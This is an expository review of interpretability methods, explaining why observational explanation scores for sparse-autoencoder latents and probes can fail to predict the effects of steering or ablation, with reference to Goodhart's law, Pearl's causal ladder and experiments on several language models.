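# Explanation scores as proxies: Goodhart's law and the gap between observation and intervention in interpretability

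## Explanation scores, interventions and Goodhart's law

Interpretability is the part of machine learning research that studies which components inside a trained neural network carry which information, and which of them matter for a given output. An explanation can be a diagram of the components a model needs for some task, or a plain English sentence about what a single component responds to. A large language model has far more components than anyone could check by hand, so researchers give each explanation a score, a number meant to measure how good it is. They use these explanation scores to decide which explanations to keep and which tools to build on. In effect, they also use them to predict what will happen when someone changes the component an explanation describes.

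Many of these scores come from running a network on ordinary text and recording what it does, but the forecast is about a network that someone has altered. The score is then a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the quantity of interest, which here is the effect of a specified edit. Economists met a similar problem in the 1970s and called it Goodhart's law.

### Activations, probes and latents

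A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a long list of numbers called the activation vector, h. Later layers turn these vectors into a probability for every possible next token.

A probe is a small classifier or regression that a researcher trains to read a property from h. The researcher has to choose the property beforehand and supply labelled examples. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the hypothetical case of a linear probe on layer 12 that tells positive from negative texts with 92% accuracy.

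A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a separate network, trained to rewrite h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + error

Each d is a fixed direction in the model's activation space, and its z is the amount of that direction present on the current token. Nearly every z is zero. Each dictionary entry is called a latent, and it fires on a token when its z is above zero.

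Latents come without names, so researchers have a language model write a short description of the text on which a latent fires. They then test the description by giving it to a language model, which must use it alone to predict where the latent is active on other text. The automated interpretability score measures how well the model does this. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) gives the scoring model the description and a document, and has it rate every token on ten levels, from "nothing to do with the description" to the strongest possible instance of it. The paper also trains a small text encoder to make the predictions and scores it by the Pearson correlation between predicted and recorded activations. A correlation of 1 means a perfect positive linear relationship, and 0 means no linear relationship.

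Suppose, as a running example, that a latent has the description "names of national languages", which gets a high score because it predicts very well where the latent fires. A developer who wants the model to name languages more readily adds the latent's direction d to the activations. She expects this to make "Turkish" more likely after the words "In Turkey, people commonly speak". The score depends on z, the record of where the latent fired. But the effect of her edit depends on d and on what the later layers do with it, neither of which was used to compute the score.

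### Editing a network

Adding a direction in this way is called steering. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) write the common edits as changes to h. Steering replaces h with h + εd, where ε sets the strength. Ablation removes a component's activation. For a latent, zero-ablation subtracts zd from h, while mean-ablation replaces z with a reference average. Patching replaces all or part of the activation with its value from a run on another input.

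To measure what an edit did, one compares outputs. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the intervention effect of a set of components S on an input x as

s(S, x) = M(f(x)) − M(f(x with S replaced))

where f is the model and M is a number computed from its output, such as the probability of the right answer. The average of s over the prompts that represent some behaviour is the effect of S on that behaviour. A positive value means that the replacement lowered M. The value depends on what replaces the original activations, on M and on the prompts, so a latent has no single "effect" until someone has fixed all of these.

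The Turkish prompt comes from an experiment by Guo and colleagues on Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from Google. The model gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. They had ranked latents by a feature-importance statistic computed from recorded activations and outputs, without using written descriptions. Setting the top-ranked latent to zero barely changed the probability, while setting the 23rd-ranked latent to zero raised it to 0.403, even though the first edit was four times larger. They chose this example after their main analyses, as the only case that met a selection rule they had written by then, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

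### Association and intervention

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, sorts causal questions into three rungs of a ladder. Questions on the lowest rung are about association, or whether A and B go together, and observed data are enough to answer them. Questions on the next rung are about intervention, or whether B changes if someone changes A. Evidence from a lower rung does not by itself support a claim on a higher one.

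Joshi and colleagues illustrate the ladder with refusal, where a chat model declines a request. For each prompt in a set, y is 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it complies, and h is the model's representation at one layer. The associational question is whether h carries information about y (p(y | h) ≠ p(y)). If it does, a researcher can say that refusal is decodable from this layer, but not yet that the model represents refusal there or that the layer computes it. An earlier layer could encode another concept that influences both h and the refusal. For example, if most of the refused prompts contained violent vocabulary, a probe could succeed by detecting that vocabulary.

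To answer the interventional question, she sets h to a chosen value h̃, leaves the rest of the computation intact, and compares p(y | do(h := h̃)) with p(y). Pearl's "do" marks a value that an experimenter has imposed rather than one that occurred on its own. If refusals become more frequent, she can say that intervening at this layer changes refusal under the conditions she tested. This is a narrow claim about control. An edit elsewhere might have the same effect, so she can't claim to have found *the* refusal mechanism. The edit may also fail on new jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's refusals).

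Counterfactuals, on the top rung, concern a single case. For example, if a jailbreak succeeded on a particular prompt, what change to the activations would have made the model refuse? Joshi and colleagues argue that answering this requires a model of what stays fixed between the actual run and the imagined one, and that ordinary patching does not provide it.

The field's vocabulary makes it easy to overstate a causal claim without noticing. "The model encodes X" can mean that a probe can decode X, or that the model computes with X. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues used language models to sort 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers by the rung of the causal ladder that the method reached and the rung that the wording implied. In 53.5% of the claims with valid ratings, the wording allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supported. This figure is uncertain, partly because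 the coding scheme counts "encodes" and "represents" as counterfactual language, which many authors would not intend. When the researchers excused the claims that rested only on such conventions, the share fell to 47%. Human adjudication also covered only about 25 claims.

### Observational and interventional scores

An observational score uses only the activations and outputs a model produces when nothing is altered. Examples are the automated interpretability score and the accuracy of a probe. An interventional score uses what changes when someone deliberately alters an input or an internal activation. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026), a study of models that reason in their activations instead of in written text, makes much the same distinction between information observable in activations and information the model causally uses. A few common procedures are harder to classify.

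A gradient is the vector of slopes ∇F(h), which gives how fast an output F, such as the log-probability of "Turkish", would change if each coordinate of h moved slightly. Software computes it in one backward pass without editing h, so Joshi and colleagues class gradient methods as associational. Guo and colleagues, however, use the gradient to estimate the effect of an edit. For a small steering edit, ε times the dot product of d and ∇F(h) approximates F(h + εd) − F(h). They average this product over prompts to get the edit's first-order effect, which they call its intervention attribution. A gradient does not fit the definition of an observational score, because computing it requires the model's weights and not just a record of activations and outputs. It is not a measured effect either. A large edit can move h to a region where the slopes differ, so the prediction needs checking against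 actual edits. It is best to keep gradients separate from both kinds of score and treat them as predictions of an intervention's effect that use the mechanism itself.

Deleting a word from the prompt is an intervention because it deliberately changes the input, but it does not isolate a component. Removing "Turkey" may stop the language latent from activating and make "Turkish" less likely, but both changes could follow separately from the missing word, even if the latent contributes nothing to the output. The deletion therefore shows the effect of the word on the output, not the effect of the latent. Joshi and colleagues are not quite consistent about this. They list prompt changes among the interventions, but elsewhere they classify the output change from deleting one token of one input as association. They seem to be concerned about generality in the second case, because they accept the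 same output change as interventional evidence once a researcher averages it over a stated distribution of inputs. For this section's purposes, a score based on deletions is interventional with respect to the input but does not measure the effect of editing a latent.

A probe can also be used in an experiment called amnesic probing (Elazar and colleagues, 2021), in which the researcher fits the probe, removes from h the information that it uses, and lets the model continue. The probe's accuracy is an observational score, and the change in the output after the removal is an interventional one. Researchers need to report the two separately, because a property may be easy to decode even when removing it does not change the output. The interventional score covers only the information that the particular probe found. As Joshi and colleagues point out, many probes can reach the same accuracy while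 picking out different directions, and the model may use a direction that the removal left in place.

### Goodhart's law

In *Whither Now?* (1997), Charles Goodhart recounts that the Bank of England, where he was an adviser, asked him to find out whether the demand for money was predictable, meaning that the money people held moved in a stable way with incomes and interest rates. In 1970 it seemed to be, both for narrow money (M1) and for a broader measure, £M3, which included interest-bearing deposits. The Bank preferred £M3 for judging monetary conditions. It also cited the stable relation as one argument for ending direct controls on bank lending in 1971 and relying on interest rates instead.

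Within a couple of years the relation for £M3 had broken down, while the one for M1 held. Critics blamed lax monetary policy, but Goodhart attributes much of the breakdown to the change of regime, which left banks free to compete by offering far better rates on deposits, until some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had borrowed. Similar relations became unreliable in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974, and the worst failure was almost always in the central bank's preferred indicator.

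Goodhart turned this into what he calls a jocular footnote for a conference in Australia in 1975. In the version quoted in *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999), an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Goodhart's law* (2018), apparently an online copy of Goodhart's own encyclopedia entry, describes a throwaway line based on some limited empirical observation and no deeper analysis.

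The better-known version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, credit it to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Her article *'Improving ratings'* (1997) was about audit in British universities, where outside scrutiny of teaching, research and administration was growing.

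Goodhart's sentence concerns a relation between quantities, and what happens to it when an authority relies on it to control something. The relation can fail even if nobody wants a higher reading. The Bank's statisticians could go on adding up £M3 as before, but its link to incomes and interest rates failed. By Goodhart's account, the British government published numerical monetary targets only under the pressure of the 1976 sterling crisis. Strathern's wording concerns the measure itself, and it fits best where people have a stake in the reading, as a university has in its ratings. It also assumes that the measure was good to begin with. Thomas and Uminsky add that in deep learning a measure is a target by definition, because training consists of adjusting a network's parameters to reduce a cost function.

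Steele insists that Goodhart's law concerns genuine regularities that depend on the institutions of their time, not spurious correlations. The economist Robert Lucas gave the related argument its stricter form, the Lucas critique, which holds that people adapt to policy, so a relation estimated under one policy may not hold under the next. Steele's example, however, shows a different problem. Purchases of wedding rings correlate with weddings a few months later and with births after that. A government that wants fewer births restricts ring sales, but couples marry and have children without rings. Restricting sales would never have reduced births, even though ring sales predicted births fairly well as long as nobody interfered.

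An explanation score can fail in the same way as the rings. The description "names of national languages" may predict perfectly where the latent fires, even though the later layers make almost no use of its direction. Steering with the latent then fails from the start. This can happen without anyone optimising the score, because the score never tracked the effect of steering.

In the other failure, the score tracks how well latents steer until it becomes a target, which is the case Strathern's sentence describes. Suppose the high-scoring latents in an existing dictionary do steer well. A laboratory then trains new SAEs to raise the score, or generates hundreds of descriptions for every latent and keeps the best-scoring one. The scores go up, but steering stays the same or gets worse. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses the law's name more broadly,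 and one of its variants, for proxies with no causal link to the goal, also covers the wedding ring example.

The two failures require different evidence. A researcher can detect the first by editing each of a set of latents that were not selected by score and comparing the effects with the scores. To detect the second, she needs to make that comparison both before and after the score became a target. If she has only the later comparison and it shows a weak relation, she cannot tell whether optimisation destroyed the relation or whether it was never there. Easing off the optimisation would help only if optimisation had destroyed it.

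## Why observing a model does not settle what an intervention will do

Even if the developer with the language latent records the latent's activation and the model's output on every prompt she has, she may not be able to predict the effect of steering from that data. Guo and colleagues prove that this can happen whichever statistic she computes. They also show exactly why one common statistic, the coefficient of a linear probe, differs from the first-order effect of an edit.

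### The argument

The activation vectors at all token positions in one layer of the model can be joined into a single long vector H. The later layers turn H into an output F(H), such as the log-probability of "Turkish". Observational scores use only recorded pairs of H and F(H).

Ordinary prompts show the value of F only at the activations those prompts produce. Suppose the developer has two prompts, with activations x₁ and x₂. By comparing their outputs, she can learn how F changes between these two points, but not how it changes at right angles to the line joining them. More prompts cover more directions. Guo and colleagues write V for the set of all directions one can build by scaling and adding differences between observed activations.

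An edit can fall outside V. In steering, the edit Δ is a multiple of the latent's direction d at one token position, and SAE training does not guarantee that activations on these prompts vary along d.

Once an edit leaves V, two response functions can agree on every recorded prompt and still disagree about the edit. Take any vector ζ at right angles to V and define

G(x) = F(x) + ζ · (x − x₁)

For a recorded activation x, the difference x − x₁ lies in V, so the added term is zero and G(x) = F(x). After the edit, the two outputs differ by ζ · Δ, and we can choose ζ to make this difference as large as we like, with either sign. F and G would produce the same record, so every observational score has the same value under both and cannot determine the effect of the edit.

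Proposition 1 of the paper gives the general version. Let Δ(H) be the edit on a prompt with activation H, ū the average edit over prompts, and α(Δ) = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)] the first-order effect. If ū does not lie in V, then for every real number a, some response function matches all the observations and gives α(Δ) = a. In statistical terms, α(Δ) is not identified, because the evidence and the stated assumptions do not determine even its sign. The same holds for the full effect of a large edit, so the problem does not come from the gradient approximation.

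The proof assumes that the set of possible response functions contains the true F, and that adding a linear function and a constant to any function in the set gives another function in the set. Assuming that the response is smooth or gently curved doesn't rule out G, because G is exactly as curved as F everywhere. Assuming that the response is linear doesn't rule it out either, because the sum of two linear functions is linear. But the later layers of a transformer are a specific function, and the proposition would not apply to someone who knew enough about them to rule out G. In the extreme case, that person would know all the weights.

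### Two coordinates that always agree

In a small example from Guo and colleagues, the activation has two coordinates that are always equal, H = (X, X), and the output is the second coordinate, F(x) = x₂. A researcher fits a probe to the first coordinate and finds that the output rises by 1 whenever that coordinate rises by 1. She predicts that adding 1 to the first coordinate will raise the output by 1. The true effect is 0, because the output depends only on the second coordinate, which her edit does not change.

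Here V contains only multiples of (1, 1), so it does not include the edit (1, 0). For any number t, the function x₂ + t(x₁ − x₂) fits every observation perfectly, and under that function her edit would have an effect of t. The true value of t is 0, while the probe's forecast corresponds to t = 1. More prompts would not help her determine t as long as the two coordinates keep moving together.

Steering with the language latent could fail in the same way if that latent always fires alongside another and later layers use only the other. A related ambiguity affects training. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue in *The Attribution Impossibility* that near-equally good models can rank strongly correlated input features in opposite orders.

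The evidence on how often edits leave V is weaker than it looks. Guo and colleagues compared only prompts with the same task, the same answer and the same length in tokens. No such group had more than eleven prompts, so V had at most ten dimensions, while the activation at the final position alone had between 768 and 4,096 coordinates. The median share of a steering edit's length that lay outside V was between 99.94% and 99.97%, but almost any direction in a space of thousands of dimensions would lie mostly outside a ten-dimensional subspace. The result confirms that the proposition applies to these small groups but, as the researchers note, does not show that language in general produces no variation in those directions.

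With a large and varied corpus, V could be the whole space, and Proposition 1 would then not prevent learning first-order effects from observation. However, the researcher would have to estimate how the output responds to thousands of coordinates at once, and the usual scores measure one latent at a time.

### Three reasons why a probe's forecast can be wrong

A correlation can rank latents, but it can't be used on its own to predict how far a given edit will move the output. To forecast that change in the output's units, Guo and colleagues fit a least-squares line that predicts the output from the latent's score d · h, where h is the activation at the final token position. They multiply the line's slope, β, by the edit's average change to the score to get the probe-implied change, ρ(Δ). For a single latent and a fixed target, a correlation is β rescaled, and so is a difference in class means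 when the target has only two values. Problems with β therefore also affect forecasts made from those statistics.

The gap between the probe's forecast and the first-order effect splits exactly into three terms:

ρ(Δ) − α(Δ) = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit-gradient covariance

A small example shows each of them separately. The first five columns of this table come from Guo and colleagues, and the last comes from putting the edited values into F.

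| Activation | Output F | Edit | Probe's forecast ρ | First-order effect α | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1, equally often | x³ | add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| (X, X) | x₂ | add 1 to the first coordinate | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 or 2, equally often | x²/4 | set to 0 | −½ | −1 | −½ |

The **Stein residual** arises because a regression slope describes how the output differs between prompts, whereas the effect of an edit depends on the slope of F at each prompt. In the cubic example, the line through the two observed points has slope 1, but the curve has slope 3 at both points. The residual is zero if F is linear or if the activations follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The Gaussian case follows from an identity that Charles Stein published in 1981. Activations in a sparse autoencoder are far from Gaussian, because most latents are inactive on most tokens and strongly active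 on a few. We should expect a residual whenever the output responds nonlinearly to such a latent.

The **omitted-variable term** accounts for the whole gap in the example with two equal coordinates. Its name comes from econometrics, where leaving a relevant variable out of a regression causes its effect to be attributed to the included variables that correlate with it. The term is zero when the edit moves the activation in the same way as natural variation in the latent's score does, or when the output doesn't depend on the difference. With SAEs, the term often comes from token position. Ablating a latent removes it wherever it fires, but a probe on the final position reads only that position. If the latent fires on "Turkey" and never on the last word of the prompt, the probe predicts no change, whatever the ablation does. The term can also arise when an SAE splits one concept over several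 latents that fire together.

The **edit-gradient covariance** can be nonzero only when the edit differs from prompt to prompt. It is zero for steering, which adds the same vector every time. Zero-ablation removes a lot where the latent fires strongly and nothing where it is silent. Suppose a latent fires with strength 10 on one prompt in ten, and the output's slope along the latent's direction is 1 on that prompt and 0 on the others. The average activation is 1 and the average slope is 0.1, so multiplying the averages suggests that ablation lowers the output by 0.1. The actual drop is 10 on one prompt in ten and 0 on the rest, which averages to 1. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, this covariance was larger than the product of the averages for 52% of the selected latents in GPT-2, 34% and 39% in two Gemma models, and 17% in a Llama model.

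In the last row of the table, the probe's forecast equals the actual effect, while the gradient's forecast is twice that size. The identity measures how far a probe is from the *first-order* effect, which can differ from the actual effect when an edit is as drastic as an ablation. A large term in the decomposition therefore does not by itself prove that the probe has failed.

### Filters and patterns

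Guo and colleagues connect the omitted-variable term to a distinction from brain imaging. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) contrasts two uses of brain recordings. A paralysed patient who communicates through a computer needs a decoder that extracts a mental state as accurately as possible, while a surgeon needs to know where in the brain a function is located. Researchers commonly trained a decoder to extract mental states and then read its weights as a map of where functions are located.

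Suppose one electrode records the signal of interest plus a heartbeat, x₁ = s + d, and a second electrode records only the heartbeat, x₂ = d. The best decoder subtracts the second recording from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). The second electrode gets as much weight as the first although it records none of the signal. Statisticians call such a channel a suppressor variable, because its only use is to cancel noise. In another example, the channel without any information about the task gets twice the weight of the informative one, and using both channels raises the correlation with the true label from 0.83 to 0.92.

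Haufe and colleagues call the decoder's weights a filter. The corresponding pattern describes how strongly the extracted signal shows up in each channel. For a linear decoder one can calculate it with a formula that *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) restates as

A = Σₓ W Σₛ⁻¹

where W holds the filters, Σₓ is the covariance of the channels and Σₛ is the covariance of the extracted signals. With one signal, this is simply the covariance of each channel with the decoder's output, up to scale. If the signal and the heartbeat are uncorrelated, the pattern for the two electrodes is proportional to (1, 0), as it should be.

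In a language model, the latent's direction d is a filter when used to compute the score d · h. The corresponding pattern is how all of H tends to move when this score rises by one on ordinary prompts. The probe's coefficient describes how the output changes along the pattern, whereas steering moves the activation along d. In the example with two equal coordinates, the pattern is (1, 1) and the edit is (1, 0), but the output depends only on the second coordinate, which the edit leaves unchanged. If the researcher had added 1 to both coordinates, her forecast of 1 would have been correct. But that is a different edit, because it also moves everything that normally accompanies the latent.

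Whether a pattern or a filter is the right explanation depends on the question. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) criticises gradient-based explanations because, for a linear model, they reduce to the weight vector and so give credit to suppressor variables. This criticism is fair when the question is which inputs carry information about the target. But the filter's weight of −1 correctly predicts what happens to the *decoder's output* when someone alters the second electrode's reading, and the pattern's 0 does not. The developer's question about steering is of this second kind, because she wants to know how the model uses a direction, even if that direction carries no information about languages.

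### What the experiments found

Guo and colleagues tested how much these differences matter in four language models (GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B), using one published SAE at one layer of each. Their eleven tasks included naming capitals and official languages, completing antonyms, and adding two-digit numbers. They used 7,063 prompts to select latents and another 1,755 to evaluate them. They measured the output as the log-probability of the correct answer, in units of its standard deviation within the task.

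For latents that the feature-importance statistic had selected, the first-order effect of steering was a median of 2.8% to 4.6% of the probe's coefficient, depending on the model.

Noise accounts for part of the 20- to 35-fold gap between probe coefficients and effects. With so few prompts in each group, estimates of β scatter widely, which makes the typical coefficient look too large. Even in a simulation where the true coefficient always equals the first-order effect, the median ratio was only about 7% on Gemma-2-9B and 23% on GPT-2. The observed ratios were lower than all 20,000 simulated medians in every model, so noise does not explain the whole gap. The gap is harder to establish for individual latents, where a test for a difference between coefficient and effect was significant for 227 of the 756 combinations of a latent and a task.

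The coefficient also depends on choices unrelated to the edit. When the probe could use neighbouring token positions as well as the last one, the sign of the latent's coefficient flipped in 108 of the 361 cases where the comparison was possible, although the effect of steering had not changed.

The researchers then steered the models and compared the results with both forecasts. They chose the latents with the largest probe coefficients and moved the activation by a small step, a quarter of a standard deviation of the latent's score. The gradient's forecast was closer than the probe's in all 380 cases, and the median ratio of measured to forecast effect was between 1.000 and 1.001.

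This agreement is unsurprising, because gradients should be almost exact for very small steps, and these steps typically changed the probability of the answer by less than a tenth of a percent. A disagreement would probably have meant a programming error. The coefficient, however, predicted the effect poorly here, since it was typically 130 to 400 times as large as the measured effect.

Setting a single latent to zero is a harder test, because the edit can be large and nobody chose its size to suit the gradient. Among ablations that changed the output, the gradient's forecast had the right sign in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for the probe's.

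The 17% success rate is well below the 50% expected from guessing because the researchers counted a forecast of zero as a wrong sign, and the probe forecasts zero whenever the latent is inactive at the final position. Excluding these cases, their breakdown includes 331 combinations of latent and task in which both the probe and the gradient forecast a change of more than a thousandth of a standard deviation. The two forecasts had the same sign in 217 of these, or about two thirds. This compares the probe with the gradient, not with the measured effect, but it suggests that when a probe forecasts a nonzero change, the sign is right more often than not. However, where the signs agreed, the probe's forecast was typically 7 to 11 times larger than the gradient's.

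The probe forecast poorly partly because it used only the last token. When the researchers instead used probes on a latent's score or activation averaged over the whole prompt, forecasts of exactly zero almost disappeared. But the averaged probes still overstated the first-order effect several times over, and on the Gemma models they got its sign wrong in roughly half of the cases.

The gradient's predictions correlated with the measured effects of ablation at above 0.9 for GPT-2 and Llama, but only about 0.6 for the two Gemma models. For the Gemma models, the gradient predicts the direction of an effect well but its size less accurately.

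**Large steering steps.** People who steer a model usually want a visible effect, so they use steps much larger than a quarter of a standard deviation. Guo and colleagues repeated the test with steps as large as the latent's highest recorded activation. The measured effect per unit of steering differed from the gradient's forecast by more than half of the forecast for 4% to 24% of the latents from the feature-importance selection, depending on the model. With steps five times that size, the share rose to between 65% and 74%. Even then, the gradient was closer to the measured effect than the probe's coefficient was for at least 95% of latents. This is a weak test, because a forecast of no change would also beat any coefficient more than twice the size of the effect.

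The way they measured these effects also favours the gradient. They steered each latent both forwards and backwards and took half the difference between the two outputs. This cancels any part of the response that is the same in both directions, but that part remains when a developer steers only forwards.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, suggest that this is exactly the part that matters most. They study gradient forecasts of patching, and find that most of the error comes from the curvature of the output along the edit. To second order, the effect of an edit δ is

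∇F · δ + ½ δᵀCδ

where C is the matrix of second derivatives of F. The curvature term has the same value for δ and −δ, so it disappears when one subtracts backward from forward steering. Zhang and Wang compute it with one additional backward pass, and divide its size by that of the first-order forecast to get a reliability score. A score near 1 warns that the error may be as large as the forecast.

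In the table's quadratic example, the gradient at an activation of 2 forecasts that ablation will change the output by −2. The curvature term is +1, which gives a reliability score of 0.5 and a corrected forecast of −1, the true value. Real networks also have higher-order terms, and for large edits Zhang and Wang have to split the path into several steps and correct each one. They also report that the curvature of a neuron's own activation function can't substitute for the curvature of the full network, because it was 2 to 66 times smaller and almost uncorrelated with it.

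### Does the gap change which latents people choose?

A biased forecast would do little harm if it ranked the latents correctly. Guo and colleagues tested which rankings put the latent with the strongest steering response first, using the 28 combinations of model and task in which their feature-importance statistic had selected at least two latents. At a steering strength of one times the maximum activation, the gradient ranked that latent first in 16 of the 28, the feature-importance statistic in 3 and the probe coefficient in 1. Picking at random would give about 3. At five times the maximum activation, the gradient's count fell to 5.

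They also compared ways of choosing sets of up to ten latents. They chose each set without using the test prompts, then ablated all its latents at once on those prompts. Ablating sets chosen by gradient changed the output more than ablating sets chosen by correlation, by a rank test or by probe coefficient in all 28 combinations. Some of the differences were large. On Gemma-2-9B, the average effect was 2.2 standard deviations for sets chosen by gradient and 0.03 for sets chosen by probe coefficient.

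The gradient's advantage was much less clear over the feature-importance statistic, which is also purely observational. The gradient's sets had the larger effect in 23 of 28 combinations, but did worse on average on Gemma-2-2B. The 95% interval for the overall difference, allowing for variation between tasks, ran from −0.18 to 1.44. The results therefore show that gradients beat some popular observational statistics at choosing latents to ablate, but not that they beat all of them.

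The comparison also favored the gradient rule, which picks the set with the largest predicted effect on the log-probability of the answer, because the researchers judged all sets by their measured effect on that same quantity. A larger effect is not always better, since someone who wants to remove a single behavior from a model without disturbing anything else may prefer a latent with a smaller effect. The researchers also designed this comparison after seeing their main results, though before running it.

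### If the weights are available

Anyone who has a model's weights can compute its gradients, or make the edit and look at the result. One could therefore object that the gap between observation and intervention reflects bad habits rather than a limit in principle. Guo and colleagues largely accept the objection's premise. A fixed network with known weights has only one possible response function, and its gradients give the exact average first-order effect on the chosen prompts. For each model, each of their analyses took at most about two hours on a single processor of the kind used to train such models.

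The proposition still holds despite this objection, because it concerns what one can learn from a record of activations and outputs. No statistic computed from that record, however sophisticated, can replace the gradients and the edits. The limit applies in full to someone who receives only the record, such as an outside reviewer without access to the weights.

Developers who have a model's weights still have a practical reason to use observational scores. To compute a gradient, a developer must first choose an output, such as the log-probability of "Turkish", and a set of prompts. A description like "names of national languages" requires neither choice, so a laboratory can score a description for every latent in a dictionary before anyone knows how the latents will be used. Guo and colleagues therefore still use observational statistics to find candidates. Once the developer has chosen a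 latent and an edit, they recommend that she report the first-order effect with an interval from held-out prompts, and measure the effect of the edit itself at the strength she intends to use.

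## How well observational scores have predicted intervention effects

Since at least 2018, researchers have tested how well observational scores identify good candidates for intervention. They score components on ordinary inputs, edit the same components, and compare the scores with the effects of the edits. The reported correlations range from clearly negative to strongly positive, depending on the network, the score and the edit.

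### Selective units in image networks

Some units in an image classifier respond mostly to pictures of one class, such as cats. Researchers had long treated these selective units as the ones worth studying. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether a network also depends on them more than on other units. They scored each unit by

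selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that excites it most and μ_rest is its average over all other classes. A unit with no preference scores 0, and a unit that fires for a single class scores 1. They then set one unit at a time to zero and recorded how much the network's loss on test images rose.

In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage caused by removing it was 0.095, and many highly selective units could be removed with almost no harm. In an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. In a 50-layer network trained on the much larger ImageNet, removing selective units did no more damage than removing others.

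Depth alone could produce a negative correlation between selectivity and ablation damage, because selectivity rose from early to late layers while the damage fell. Morcos and colleagues therefore calculated the CIFAR-10 correlation separately for each layer. Most of the negative relationship came from the early layers, and the later layers showed none. The researchers got similar results with mutual information, which also counts a little information about many classes, so the choice of score doesn't explain the result either. They concluded that studying a network through its most selective units may be misleading.

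*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) replied within months. It also removed single units, but measured the drop in accuracy separately for each class. Removing one unit often hurt accuracy badly on a few classes, and the unit's selectivity predicted that drop reasonably well.

Both findings can be true. Suppose a network sorts images into 1,000 equally common classes, and removing one unit lowers accuracy on a single class by 30 percentage points without affecting the others. Overall accuracy falls by 0.03 points. An engineer who wants to shrink the network can remove the unit with little effect on overall accuracy, but the loss matters to anyone who needs that class. Selectivity was a poor proxy for the effect on overall accuracy but a useful one for the effect on individual classes, so the score's validity depends on which effect it is meant to predict.

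Ablating single units can also understate their importance, because removing one of two units that carry the same information changes little, even though removing both may change a lot. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes a study that confirmed the original result for single units but found signs that selectivity helps when it removed many units together. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) calls that benefit mild. In another study covered by the 2020 review, removing units strongly tuned to edge orientation hurt accuracy more than removing weakly tuned ones.

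### Input scores and output scores

In language models, Huang and colleagues (2023) scored written explanations of neurons both observationally and interventionally, and Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that probes of similar accuracy can differ in causal effect. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, cite Huang and colleagues as evidence that neurons fail to activate on some text that fits their explanations and activate on some that doesn't. They also cite a 2024 study by Paulo and colleagues as finding a weak negative correlation, on average, between explanations of this kind and the causal role of SAE latents.

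Arad and colleagues propose two scores for a latent, one for what it responds to and one for what it does to the model's output. Both start from a list of 20 tokens that the latent seems to promote. The list comes from a technique called the logit lens, which multiplies the latent's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into a logit for each token. The 20 tokens whose logits rise most make up the list.

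The *input score* compares the list with the text on which the latent fires. Each of 20 to 100 sentences that activate the latent strongly contributes its highest-activation token, and the score is the share of these tokens that appear in the list.

The *output score* compares the list with the result of an edit. The researchers give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and steer strongly with the latent. They find the listed token that the model now ranks highest and compute

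P = (1 − r/|V|) · p

where r is the token's rank, p its probability and |V| the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The output score is the value of P with the edit minus its value without it.

The output score is interventional. The input score, like a gradient, uses the model's weights without altering anything. It is also narrower than a test of a description. A latent that fires on "Turkey" and promotes "Turkish" could have an excellent description but an input score of zero if "Turkey" isn't in the list.

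Arad and colleagues computed input and output scores for 100 random latents in every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of each model, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in the layers between. One latent in layer 8 fires on "primary" and similar tokens, with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Steering strongly with it made the model write "school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Steering with a latent in layer 22 that had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81 made the model write fluently about a girl's hair.

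The researchers then steered with each latent on 50 sentence openings and counted how many listed tokens appeared in the continuations. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 per text for all latents, and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Discarding the same number of latents at random made no significant difference. This test favours the output score because the score and the outcome both come from steering and use the same token list, so the result shows that a brief intervention predicts a longer one.

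AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods by Wu and colleagues (2025), gives a more independent measure. A language model rates each steered text for whether it contains the concept, reads fluently and follows the user's instruction, and the benchmark combines the three ratings. Wu and colleagues found that SAEs steered poorly. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over those results, but their run without a filter also scored higher than the published one. Compared with that unfiltered run, keeping only latents with output scores of at least 0.1 raised the average from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 (a factor of about 1.9) and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31 (about 1.2).

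Even these gains may overstate the filter's benefit. The benchmark pairs each concept with a latent, so discarding a latent also discards its concept. The filtered average covers fewer concepts, and these may be easier to steer towards. A higher average therefore doesn't show that the filter finds a better latent for any given concept.

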